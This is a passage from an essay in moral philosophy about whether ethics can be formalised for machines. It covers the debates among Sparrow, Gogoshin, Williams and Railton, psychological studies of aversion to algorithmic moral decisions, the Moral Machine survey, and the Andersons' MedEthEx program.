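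Logic and mathematics are flexible enough for the phenomena that particularists describe. Horty designed his logic of reasons, on which Dargasz based his system, for rules that hold by default and give way to other rules. A logician can formalise a reason that counts for an action in one case and against it in another, as long as she can specify what makes the difference. The objection counts against her if she claims that her model covers every case, but people who treat their models as idealisations don't claim this.

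The objection applies with more force to a running program than to a logician's model, because a robot still does something when it meets a case its code leaves out. Its designers might reasonably accept some errors in exchange for a code that nurses can learn and predict. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly raises the possibility that people might do better with a simple public code even if particularism is true. Dancy answers that morality is not a device that somebody set up for a purpose. A care robot's code is such a device, so his answer gives its designers no reason to give up the code.

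The designers would still have to decide when the robot should ignore its code and call a nurse. It can easily call one when a case doesn't match anything on its list. The case of the resident who refused her tablet for her neighbour's sake is harder, because it looks like an ordinary competent refusal on every feature the robot checks. Recognising that something unlisted matters is the ability McDowell described, and the designers can't provide it by adding an instruction to watch for unusual cases.

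A network trained on nurses' verdicts might acquire some of that ability, and the argument from uncodifiability doesn't rule this out. But the network would lack the ready justifications that the Andersons wanted from explicit principles. If a nurse asked why it had accepted a refusal, its designers might have to search its hidden units for a standard before they could answer, as Guarini did with the Jack and Jill cases.

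## The objection that a procedure leaves out the person who decides

Some philosophers would object to the network trained on nurses' verdicts even if it were right about every refusal in the care home and nobody could say its designers had failed to capture morality. They think a moral decision has to be somebody's decision, and that a procedure can give the correct answer and still leave that person out.

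### Adam, Brian and Charles

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) bases this objection on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita and introduces it with stories about taking advice.

Adam must decide on medical care for his father, Zack, who is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors stop treating him, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do all they can, he will most likely live for another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and cannot decide. A friend mentions a phone app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. Adam does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

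Brian, who struggles with compound interest, uses an app to work out what a mortgage will cost him. Charles takes his unreliable car to a garage that a friend trusts and follows the engineer's advice.

Sparrow thinks that Brian and Charles behave sensibly and that Adam is a fool. Adam's thinking is shallower than it should be, whereas it would be odd to call Brian shallow for not reflecting on compound interest. If the advice is bad, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they relied on a good source and were not at fault. Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about what he decided, not about how the app reasoned.

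Gaita's explanation is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone competent could do the same sum for Brian, but if Adam hands his decision to someone else, he is still responsible for having done so. Sparrow means that Adam's character and history are part of the situation and part of what makes his thinking about it good or bad. For Gaita, sentimentality about a dying father is itself a way of being wrong, whereas tiredness may cause a mistake in arithmetic but is not itself a mistake. Sparrow doesn't mean that moral questions are matters of opinion, since Adam could fully approve of his choice and still be wrong.

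The story is persuasive as a criticism of Adam but less so as a criticism of machines. He would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned a real panel of ethicists and obeyed them without thinking any further. Sparrow therefore needs another argument to show that a machine is a worse adviser than a person.

### Having something to say

Sparrow draws on Gaita's account of moral authority. On this account, some people have something to say about grief or forgiveness and others don't, even if they say the same things. The first group speak seriously, as people who may have to answer for their words, and their lives give those words weight. Sparrow remarks that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when printed on a tea towel. He adds that if ethics were like science, a course in it could consist of a short handout listing the main principles.

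Sparrow argues that a machine has no life that could show whether it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice expressive enough for people to tell real wisdom from an imitation. He concludes that a machine can be called neither wise nor foolish, since nothing would distinguish one from the other. A machine can only help Adam frame the problem, as a book can, and cannot advise him the way a friend who had once faced the same choice could.

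Sparrow also denies that machines can make moral decisions of their own. He argues that a decision is a moral one for somebody only if it makes sense to imagine her feeling remorse about it. For a machine, it would have to make sense to say that guilt had blighted its life or that forgiveness had transformed it. Sparrow struggles to imagine this, and suspects that if it ever did make sense, people would no longer be sure they were dealing with a machine. Until then, designers and users face the dilemmas and are responsible for the results. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use the machine when the stakes are high enough.

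The argument about authority concerns how much weight to give advice, not whether the advice is right. A glib stranger who tells Adam to continue the treatment may be correct, and Sparrow should agree, since he believes that moral questions have right answers. He insists that moral authority is not a kind of reliability. If so, a machine could lack moral authority and still reliably do the right thing, which is all that most designers of care robots want from it.

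### Gogoshin's reply

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) accepts that ethics is too complex for anyone to presume that machines can be moral, but doubts Sparrow has shown that they can't be. Gogoshin begins the reply by retelling Adam's story with an AI called Hal, which has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his moral responses. Adam can't decide, time is short, and tossing a coin seems flippant. He reasons that he knew his father best and that Hal knows him best, so he takes Hal's advice, aware that no answer is perfect and that he will have to live with the result.

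Gogoshin expects readers not to blame this Adam, and they probably won't, but largely because Adam has thought about the decision and accepts that it is his. Hal's contribution is less clear. Predicting what Adam would choose is little help to him when he cannot choose, and an accurate prediction might just repeat his faults. Gogoshin recognises that a good adviser should also point out considerations Adam has missed. Hal might be able to do this without any moral standing. Someone could sensibly decide to live by a message on a tea towel without knowing anything about who wrote it. This is a good answer to Sparrow's example, but it still relies on the reader to recognise that the message is worth following.

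Gogoshin also points out that people do wrong more often because they are weak-willed, selfish or inattentive than because a dilemma baffles them. A machine might be better than a person at acting on its own advice. Remorse helps people to reform, but other things might also make an agent notice what matters and respond to it. The objection that a machine gets its values from outside also applies to people, at least in part. These points should lower confidence in Sparrow's conclusion, but they don't give a positive reason to think that Hal is a moral agent. Gogoshin claims only to see no reason yet to exclude machines like Hal.

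### A soldier who obeys every rule

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that nobody can codify moral judgement, and they had a second objection to autonomous weapons that does not depend on the first. Simpson (2024) explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that they meant it to apply even to weapons whose moral decisions are as good as a human's. They think that decisions about life and death require acting for the right reasons, which such weapons still could not do.

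Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the objectors' main example. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against an invader. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never counts the fact that an action would hurt someone as a reason against it. He follows orders eagerly, spares civilians, uses no more force than the rules of war allow, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without seeing anything bad in their suffering. The argument is that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine.

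They support this with an example. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, but someone who gives her them to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully. Motives therefore affect what kind of action a person performs. It is harder to explain why motives should matter to an enemy soldier who will die either way. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should make a significant difference whether a machine or a person does the killing.

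Dombrovszki replies that commanders are responsible in an army, so it may be enough for them to give orders with the right intention. He adds that the machine's likeness to a sociopath is deliberate, because armies want a machine that follows directions exactly. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) compares the weapon with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some may kill out of hatred. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so it may be preferable.

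The sociopath may also be a misleading comparison. People have good reason to fear what a man with no concern for suffering will do when he has no orders to follow, and it is hard to put that fear aside even in a story where he always obeys. With a machine, the same fear is a question about reliability, which engineers can investigate.

The argument may be more persuasive in a care home than on a battlefield. A nurse who sits with a frightened resident shows her, among other things, that somebody cares whether she is frightened. A robot could say and do the same things at the right moments, but the resident would still be missing part of what she wanted.

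### Doing right and being responsible

In 2007 the Andersons answered objections of this kind by distinguishing between being morally responsible for an action and doing the morally correct action and being able to justify it by an acceptable principle. They accepted that responsibility requires intentions and, in some sense, free will, and that it would be difficult to establish that a machine had either. But they thought a machine could do the right thing and justify it without them. They argued similarly that people need empathy to appreciate other people's suffering, but designers might train a machine to take suffering into account without feeling anything. Emotions can also lead people to act against principles they accept.

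This is a good defence of the practical aim. If the care robot rightly calls a nurse, the resident is safer, whether or not the robot is responsible for the call. The defence fits less well with the Andersons' comparison between a machine that can cite its principle and Kant's person who acts from duty. The sociopathic soldier could cite the rules of war for every shot he fires, yet he plainly acts merely in accordance with duty. A stated justification helps other people check a decision, but it may not be what moved whoever made the decision.

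Some writers think machines could at least take part in the practice of blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, and that useful ones should therefore be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it. Dargasz's simulated rescuer already does something simpler by re-ranking its rules whenever the "moral judge" corrects it. Such corrections could greatly improve a machine's behaviour, but Sparrow would say that the machine is still not a person who feels remorse.

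### One thought too many

Bernard Williams objected to decision procedures for people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes his view that no ethical theory can yield one for moral reasoning. In his best-known example, a man can rescue only one of two people, and one of them is his wife. If the man thinks that she is his wife, and then that morality allows a husband to put his wife first in such an emergency, Williams says he has had one thought too many, since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

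Williams had a related complaint about integrity, in the sense of wholeness rather than honesty. In one of his cases, George is considering a job making weapons of mass destruction. If he turns it down, his family will be poor and somebody else will do the work and cause more harm. In another, Jim can prevent the murder of twenty villagers by killing one himself. Utilitarians tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right about Jim, though readers often take both cases as counter-examples to utilitarianism.

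Williams objected to the way utilitarians reach the answer. They count the deaths, and it makes no difference in itself whether Jim or someone else does the killing. They treat the commitments that give Jim's life its point as one more set of preferences, to be set aside if the total requires it. This turns him into "a channel" between everybody's projects and the best outcome. Williams thought it absurd to demand this of Jim, because people can only deliberate from within their own lives.

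Williams also thought people are right to feel a special regret about what they have done, even when they could not have acted better. If a driver has run over a child through no fault of his own, telling him that he has nothing to feel bad about may be correct, but it is obtuse. A procedure that stops once it has selected the best option leaves out this regret. Williams's view here is close to Sparrow's.

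A robot has no wife or projects of its own, so its designers do not wrong it by making it a channel between other people's projects and the decision with the best results. Williams's objection therefore applies mainly to people who adopt the robot's method. The Andersons imagined a program that would advise people by "thinking" like an act utilitarian, prompting them to consider actions with better results than the one they had in mind. The staff deciding between treats for Ada and Joan might welcome its advice. But a woman who asked it whether to visit her dying father would already have had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many" by asking.

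### Railton's reply

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, defends consequentialism while taking this kind of complaint seriously. He describes John, an attentive husband. When a friend praises him, John says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what his wife, Anne, needs. He is sincere and fond of her, but Anne might be hurt that she matters to him through a general principle. In another example, Helen has supported her friend Lisa through a depression, and tells her that Lisa deserved the help and would do the same for her. Lisa might find this answer chilling even though Helen is thinking about duties, not consequences, so people can be alienated from their friends without calculating.

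Railton starts with the pursuit of happiness. People who care only about being happy often fail, because they treat their friends as means to it. He distinguishes subjective hedonists, who try at every opportunity to work out what would make them happiest, from objective hedonists, who think people should do whatever would in fact make them happiest, even if that means not thinking about happiness. He gives the analogy of a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. When a professional advises him to devote himself to the game itself, he does so, plays better, and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He would have abandoned the new approach if it had failed, but he doesn't think about that on court.

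A consequentialist can treat morality in the same way. *The Alienation Objection* describes Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but not much concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. Railton's example is Juan, who says that he loves his wife, Linda, and even likes her, so it means a lot to him to do things for her. He doesn't consult a principle before being kind to her, though he would change his ways if they turned out to do more harm than good. Railton adds that some distance from one's feelings can be part of love, as when a husband notices that he is being overprotective or a parent notices that she favours one child.

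Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that the problem goes beyond a person's motives. The conditions that govern a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is, so Juan's warm motives may not be enough if his marriage depends on its contribution to the general good. Railton had partly anticipated this. He argued that nearly all commitments are conditional, and that a man can love both his wife and his child for their own sakes although he could not put each of them first in a conflict. This is convincing for conditions such as "unless she becomes cruel". It is less convincing for "unless I could do more good elsewhere", because few marriages would survive if the spouses checked whether that condition applied.

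Williams thought that nobody could coherently combine living a life from the inside with justifying it from the outside. Yet people do something similar when they ask whether they are neglecting their friends and then go back to enjoying their company. Railton's reply seems to work for occasional reflection of this sort. Whether it works for consequentialism depends on how often the theory would require Juan to leave.

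### Codes, majorities and good people

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Do androids dream of being good people?*, extend the objection to machines that learn. They argue that ethics is neither following a code nor imitating other people, and their example of imitation is the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. They compare the survey with a program for marking school essays. Teachers repeatedly say which of two essays is better, and the program adjusts the coefficients of a formula until its marks agree with theirs. Designers could fit a formula to judgements about pairs of actions in the same way. But they would not want sadists among the respondents, or a machine that copied a population's prejudice against women. To exclude these, the designers have to use moral judgements that did not come from the survey.

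This is a good reason not to treat the majority's answers as the standard of right and wrong, but it doesn't show that a program trained on well-chosen verdicts would behave badly. Génova and his colleagues accept that robots may learn to do the right thing. But they think living ethically also means aiming to be a good person and responding to each human being as unique, so nobody should treat a person as "a vector of numbers".

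They also consider rewriting Asimov's first law so that a robot may not *intend* to injure a human being. The robot would then not need to foresee every effect of its actions, but somebody would have to explain what it means for a robot to intend anything.

The complaint about numbers is fair if somebody treats the numbers as the whole person. Jeremy represents Ada's interest in a visit by three numbers. A nurse also writes down Ada's temperature and dose, which does Ada no wrong as long as the nurse remembers that there is more to her. Génova and his colleagues also expect machine ethics to teach people something about human ethics, by making them reflect on what machines can be taught. They reached their own conclusions that way.

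### Jim's choice as a formula

The objection is most serious for anyone who hopes to build what Moor called a full ethical agent, or a machine whose judgments should decide how people live. It has less force against machines that only need to behave acceptably, as long as a person remains answerable for them and the service does not include caring about the people who use it.

Using a formal model to study ethics doesn't make it an agent or give it authority. A philosopher who works out what utilitarianism implies about Ada and Joan has not handed a decision to the formula, and the formula can be informative without feeling remorse. Railton's distinction also helps defend the model, because a formula can be a criterion of rightness without being a decision procedure.

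Williams's objection can still apply to what the model contains. If each death counts as −1, an impersonal sum gives Jim these values:

shooting = −1

refusing = −20

These values leave out the fact that Jim would fire the one shot and other people the twenty. A modeller can add this by counting a death at Jim's own hands k times, which changes the value of shooting to −k. Jim should then shoot if k is less than 20 and refuse if it is more. For any finite k, however large, he should still kill one person if doing so would save enough others. Somebody who thinks he should never kill an innocent person has to replace the weight with an absolute constraint, like the shield in Dargasz's system. Formalising the case in this way reveals what different views imply and takes account of who acts.

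This would not have satisfied Williams, who had already rejected the suggestion that utilitarians could enter a man's deepest commitments in the calculation as an extra negative term. Once the man is prepared to see them that way, he wrote, "the argument in any serious case is over anyway". The number k can represent how far Jim's own part in a death affects the verdict, but not what it is for Jim to live with having killed someone, even if he was right to do it. The modeller can admit this without giving up anything she has learned about k. The omission becomes a serious fault if she presents the formula as a complete account of Jim's situation, or if Jim uses it as Adam used the app.

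## Why people dislike formal ethics and what the dislike shows

Many people who have never read Williams share his resistance to calculating right and wrong, though they are more likely to call it cold than mistaken. Their dislike proves nothing by itself, but psychologists have measured it in some detail, and the results help show whether people object to the machine, the calculation or the verdict.

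### The price of a liver transplant

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. Someone who weighs a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a life against money, makes a taboo trade-off. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that people find it offensive, not just difficult, to be asked to put a price on their children.

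In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured how much offence people take at the sale of things like votes, human organs and adoption rights. They recruited 127 American students from campus political groups and identified 90 as clearly libertarian, conservative, liberal or socialist. The students judged nine such sales and five ordinary purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services. On a scale of outrage from 1 to 7, the ordinary purchases averaged 2.68 and the others 4.48. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either. Liberals and conservatives who had just read the list were also keener to campaign against auctions of adoption rights (about 5.6 out of 7) than those who had not seen it (about 4.4), as if to cleanse themselves of the thought.

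A second experiment, with 228 people, varied a decision and the thinking behind it independently. Robert, a hospital director, can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In some versions he finds the decision easy, and in others he makes it only after long thought. Participants' outrage averaged 1.51 when he chose quickly to save Johnny and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought.

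Other participants read that Robert had one liver and two sick boys. Deliberation now had the opposite effect, with outrage averaging 4.37 if he chose quickly and 3.18 if he took his time. People evidently wanted Robert to weigh one child's life carefully against another's, but not to weigh a child's life against the budget at all.

This is a real difficulty for a formula with a single scale, because the programmer has to measure Johnny, the other boy and the salaries in the same units. She could instead use a constraint like Dargasz's shield to forbid comparing the boys with money. But the hospital would spend the money on better equipment and more talented doctors, which might save other children, and she would have to decide whether the constraint still applied.

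### Aversion to machines that decide

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) mainly compared a human with a computer as the one making decisions about life, death and liberty. Separate groups of online participants from the United States and Canada rated how acceptable it was for one or the other to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

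| Decision | People recruited | Human | Computer | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The last row matters most because the computer made the same choice as the doctor, the choice turned out well, and people still found it less acceptable from the computer. The missile study had described the colonel as compassionate and the computer as totally lacking in compassion. Those descriptions might have produced the result, so Bigman and Gray repeated the study without them, and the effect was still large (d = 1.03).

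They attribute the aversion partly to a belief that computers cannot fully think or feel. The participants' ratings of the computer's mind fit this explanation, but giving it an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make its decisions significantly more acceptable. Giving it a smaller role worked better. Of 100 people who could choose who should decide about the surgery, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone.

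A better record also made people more favourable to the computer, provided they could compare it with the doctor. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent did. But among people who rated only one of the two, the higher success rate made no significant difference. The aversion is strong, but many people will set it aside when they can see that it would leave the patient worse off.

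The aversion may also have exceptions. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses a paper by Laakasuo which suggests that people may accept disobedience for the sake of a patient's autonomy more readily from a robot than from a human. If that finding is reliable, people might approve more of a care robot that refused to force tablets on a resident than of a nurse who refused.

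### Good marks for advice from language models

In more recent experiments, people have rated moral advice from AI highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly between the two.

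Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, where 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people, without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that undergraduates wrote the human evaluations and attributes the model's advantage to its style. Appiah is a much tougher comparison than undergraduates, but a rater can still mistake fluent writing for good judgement.

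Participants in these studies did not know the source of the advice, so the results don't contradict Bigman and Gray's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how knowing the source affects people's preferences. They divided 642 people into three groups and used dilemmas from the same column. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said they would rather ask an AI than a human expert 27.4 per cent of the time. The second group read Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, correctly labelled, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7 per cent.

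The jump from 27 to 47 per cent is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from whom people would ask to which advice was more useful. The difference of about 7 points between the second and third groups measures the effect of the label alone. Once people have read the advice, knowing that it comes from a machine seems to make them dislike it only slightly more.

That is not the same as liking formal ethics. A language model writes out its reasons in paragraphs rather than showing readers a sum, and in this study the researchers had given GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Someone could think such a reply wise and still be repelled by Jeremy's sums.

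### Distrust of people who maximise

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, think much of the hostility to algorithms is hostility to maximising a measured outcome. They note that Bigman and Gray did not show that aversion to algorithms is stronger for moral decisions than for others. In their own experiments, people objected more to algorithms when the decision seemed morally relevant, and expected algorithms to maximise more than humans would. People also objected to human employees whom a company had trained to maximise in the same way, which suggests that the machine is not the whole problem.

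In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) varied the adviser and the advice separately in experiments with 2,604 people in Britain. In a typical case, a human or an AI adviser either recommended killing one person because the consequences would be better, or advised against it on the grounds that killing people is just wrong. People trusted the AI less than the human even when the advice was the same. In the second experiment, the standardised coefficient for this difference was 0.29, which the researchers considered small to medium. The coefficient for preferring advisers who rejected utilitarian reasoning was 0.42, so the advice mattered at least as much as who gave it.

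Participants preferred non-utilitarian advisers partly because they disagreed with the utilitarian advice. In dilemmas about whether to help strangers or people close to you, this preference disappeared once Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. It remained in dilemmas about killing one person to save several. This suggests that people can accept the utilitarian answer and still think less of an adviser who gives it, perhaps because they wonder what else the adviser would be willing to do.

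The last experiment, with 377 people, used a dilemma based on Williams's story of Jim. A man who has planted a bomb tells James that he will call off the explosion if James kills a colleague. In one version this would save five other people, and in another about a thousand. Participants compared four advisers and put most trust in the one who always told James not to kill. They put less trust in an adviser who told him to kill to save a thousand people but not to save five. Nearly half (48.5 per cent) picked the adviser who always told James to kill as the most likely to be an AI.

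This counts against the view that people dislike exact rules. "Never kill an innocent person" is one of the easiest moral rules to program, and participants found the adviser who acted as if he followed it the most trustworthy and the most human. They saw only the advisers' answers, and might have reacted differently to code. Still, the evidence fits a dislike of maximising better than a dislike of precision, and it should worry people with a duty-based program less than people with a utilitarian one.

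### What the offence is evidence of

If many people are repelled by the calculation itself, one explanation is that they have noticed something morally important. Tetlock and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some comparisons destroy what they compare. A woman who works out how much money would make up for losing a friend has already stopped treating him as a friend, whatever figure she arrives at. Similarly, Robert's long deliberation may show that he regards Johnny's life as something a salary could outweigh. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot put into reasons.

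People feel the same outrage on behalf of very different values. In another of Tetlock and colleagues' experiments, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject speculation about how events in the Bible might have gone differently, such as the suggestion that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. Their offence showed that the speculation threatened something they held sacred, but it was no evidence that the speculation was mistaken. Offence can also fade. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer has described how many Americans in the early nineteenth century saw life insurance as a profane trade in death, while later generations saw it as a duty to one's family.

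Some of the dislike is also a response to things that hardly seem to matter morally. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* reports a study in which people thought a decision less ethical when a humanlike robot made it than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot did. A critic who uses such reactions as evidence has to explain why they reveal something about the decision and not just about the robot's appearance.

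The other explanation is that precision ends an agreement that depended on vague wording. In the care home, a resident, her daughter and the nurses might all accept that staff should respect a refusal of tablets "unless the danger is serious". The robot's designers need a number, so they tell it to call a nurse whenever a missed dose raises the chance of a hospital stay by more than one in 200. The daughter had a threshold of one in 1,000 in mind, and her mother one in 20. Both now dislike the robot's rule, and each may blame the designers for reducing a human matter to a figure. But they already disagreed before the designers chose a figure, and the vague wording had kept them from noticing.

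Learning systems can run into the same problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses the Andersons' medical program, MedEthEx, which needed one definite answer for each case and so couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

People can have good reasons for the dislike even if this second explanation is right. Vague words let the nurses treat one resident more cautiously than another without having to win an argument about it, and they leave room for people to change their minds. Publishing a figure can start a quarrel over a difference that nobody had needed to settle. But vagueness can hide an unfair practice. If the nurses respect polite residents' refusals and override those of rude residents, nobody will notice as long as the rule is only "unless the danger is serious".

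The evidence partly supports each explanation. Nearly everyone agreed that Robert should save Johnny, so hidden disagreement can't easily explain why they minded his thinking about it. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Weighing Johnny's life against the hospital's million dollars seems forbidden, but describing the money as "the lives of other patients" makes the comparison sad but respectable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had seen something wrong in the comparison itself, unless the new description corrected a mistake about what was at stake.

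A better test would vary only how precisely the adviser stated the principle, keeping the adviser and the verdict the same. None of these experiments did that. For now, the offence people take is a good reason to check the formula for mistakes, but it is weak evidence that there are any.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a more specific worry, which applies even if nobody is offended. *Value Capture* (2024) describes people with rich, subtle values who enter a setting that offers them a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up pursuing steps instead. Nguyen also discusses the rankings of American law schools, using research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants might once have had to think about what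 they wanted from a legal education, but a single published ranking lets them skip that and aim for the highest-ranked school that will admit them.

Nguyen objects to more than what the number leaves out. An institution chooses the number to suit many people at once and needs it to mean the same thing everywhere, so the institution removes whatever depends on context. A person who adopts the number as her own goal can no longer adjust that goal as she learns what matters in her life. The step counter's owner might discover that she loves slow walks with her father, but her target gives her no reason to take them.

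Suppose the manager of the care home uses Jeremy's formula to choose outings, finds it helpful, and starts to publish each nurse's monthly total of resident pleasure. A nurse who sits silently with a dying man adds almost nothing to her total, and after a year fewer nurses do it, even though nobody has decided that such company is worthless.

One objection is that people's richer values are not always better. If a manager sends his mother on every outing, a crude count of outings per resident would improve his conduct. Nguyen recognises that large organisations also need measures that strangers can understand. His argument rests on examples and doesn't show how often capture happens or how long it lasts. But it identifies a way even an accurate formula could do harm, and it explains why a philosopher who uses a formula to test utilitarianism is in less danger than a nurse whose pay depends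 on one.

### Forty million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine survey is a useful test of the worry because its designers turned a moral question into a few variables on a very large scale. Edmond Awad and colleagues put it online in 2016 and published the results in *Nature* in 2018. In each session, visitors saw 13 scenes of a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. The site generated most scenes at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a visitor would spare someone.

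The 40 million decisions came from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare fit people over large people and those of high status over those of low status. Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian countries. Visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so the decisions are not a representative sample of any country.

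Critics objected more to the survey's format. Abby Everett Jaques argued in 2019 that it presents a choice of policy for every car as a choice about one crash. A visitor who saves a doctor instead of a homeless man makes one choice in a game, but a manufacturer that programmed the same preference into its cars would make every street more dangerous for homeless people. Bigman and Gray objected in 2020 that the survey made people choose between, for example, a man and a woman, and gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray added that option, most people chose it.

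Awad and his colleagues had not proposed to settle the matter by vote. They noted that a German ethics commission had ruled out any distinction by age, and wrote that public preferences need not be the main authority on policy. But they thought officials should still know those preferences, because people may refuse to buy driverless cars, or to accept them on the roads, if they find the rules intolerable. This is a fair answer to the charge that they derived ethics from a poll. It is a weaker answer to Bigman and Gray, because an official who wants to know what the public will tolerate needs to know that most people would rather the car ignored sex and status. The paper also looked forward to machines that would follow a community's moral preferences "unerringly", which helps explain why readers took the results for a draft rulebook.

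The survey also left out most of what an engineer would ask about. In its scenarios, the victims' deaths were certain, the car knew who was a doctor, and nobody could have driven more slowly beforehand. These simplifications are harmless in a study of which features sway people, but they could lead a regulator who set out to make the roads safe for everyone to think that her job is to rank pedestrians.

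### Keeping the model apart from the thing modelled

These cases point to some safeguards, though nobody has yet tested most of them. To address the Moral Machine's missing option, designers could let a model answer "treat them equally" or "no ranking", and record how often people want that answer. The daughter's quarrel with her mother is a reason to write down beside each number who chose it and what others would have chosen. For a calculation like Ada and Joan's, the staff could report the range over which the recommendation holds, as in "Plan B, unless Ada's well-being counts for more than 1.25 times Joan's", which is harder to mistake for a moral fact than "Plan B: 1.5 points".

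The care home could also ask a nurse to record her own view before she sees the program's recommendation. When they differ, somebody would review the case without assuming that the nurse was wrong, and would note anything the program had failed to count. This takes time, and a tired nurse may learn to guess what the program will recommend. In its summary of Dietvorst and Bartels's work, Chicago Booth recommends leaving the final decision to a person when a decision has a clear moral impact, but this does little good if the nurse always agrees with the program.

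Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might have people judge the AI's reasoning alongside a human expert's before revealing which is which. They warn that this could become manipulation. It would also do nothing about value capture, since a person can judge every argument fairly and still be paid according to the score. The care home manager would do more good by keeping Jeremy's totals out of the nurses' appraisals.

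## What a program learned from medical ethics cases

Safeguards can limit the harm a formula does, but they aren't evidence that anyone has learned ethics from one. The best-known claim to have done so comes from the Andersons, who say they obtained a new moral rule from MedEthEx, their program about patients who refuse treatment.

### A refused antibiotic

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) limited the program to one dilemma. A health-care worker has recommended a treatment that her patient, a competent adult, has refused. She can accept his decision as final or try again to change his mind, but she may not force the treatment on him.

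The Andersons and Armen wanted to fill a gap in Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which lists seven duties but leaves conflicts between them to intuition. That could let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. For the program, they took a shorter list from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and kept the three duties that matter in this dilemma. Respect for autonomy requires the worker to leave the patient's decisions to him. Nonmaleficence requires her not to harm him, which here includes not allowing harm she could prevent. Beneficence requires her to promote his welfare.

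Each action receives a score for each duty: −2 for a serious violation, −1 for a lesser violation, 0 if the duty is not involved, +1 for lesser satisfaction, and +2 for greater satisfaction.

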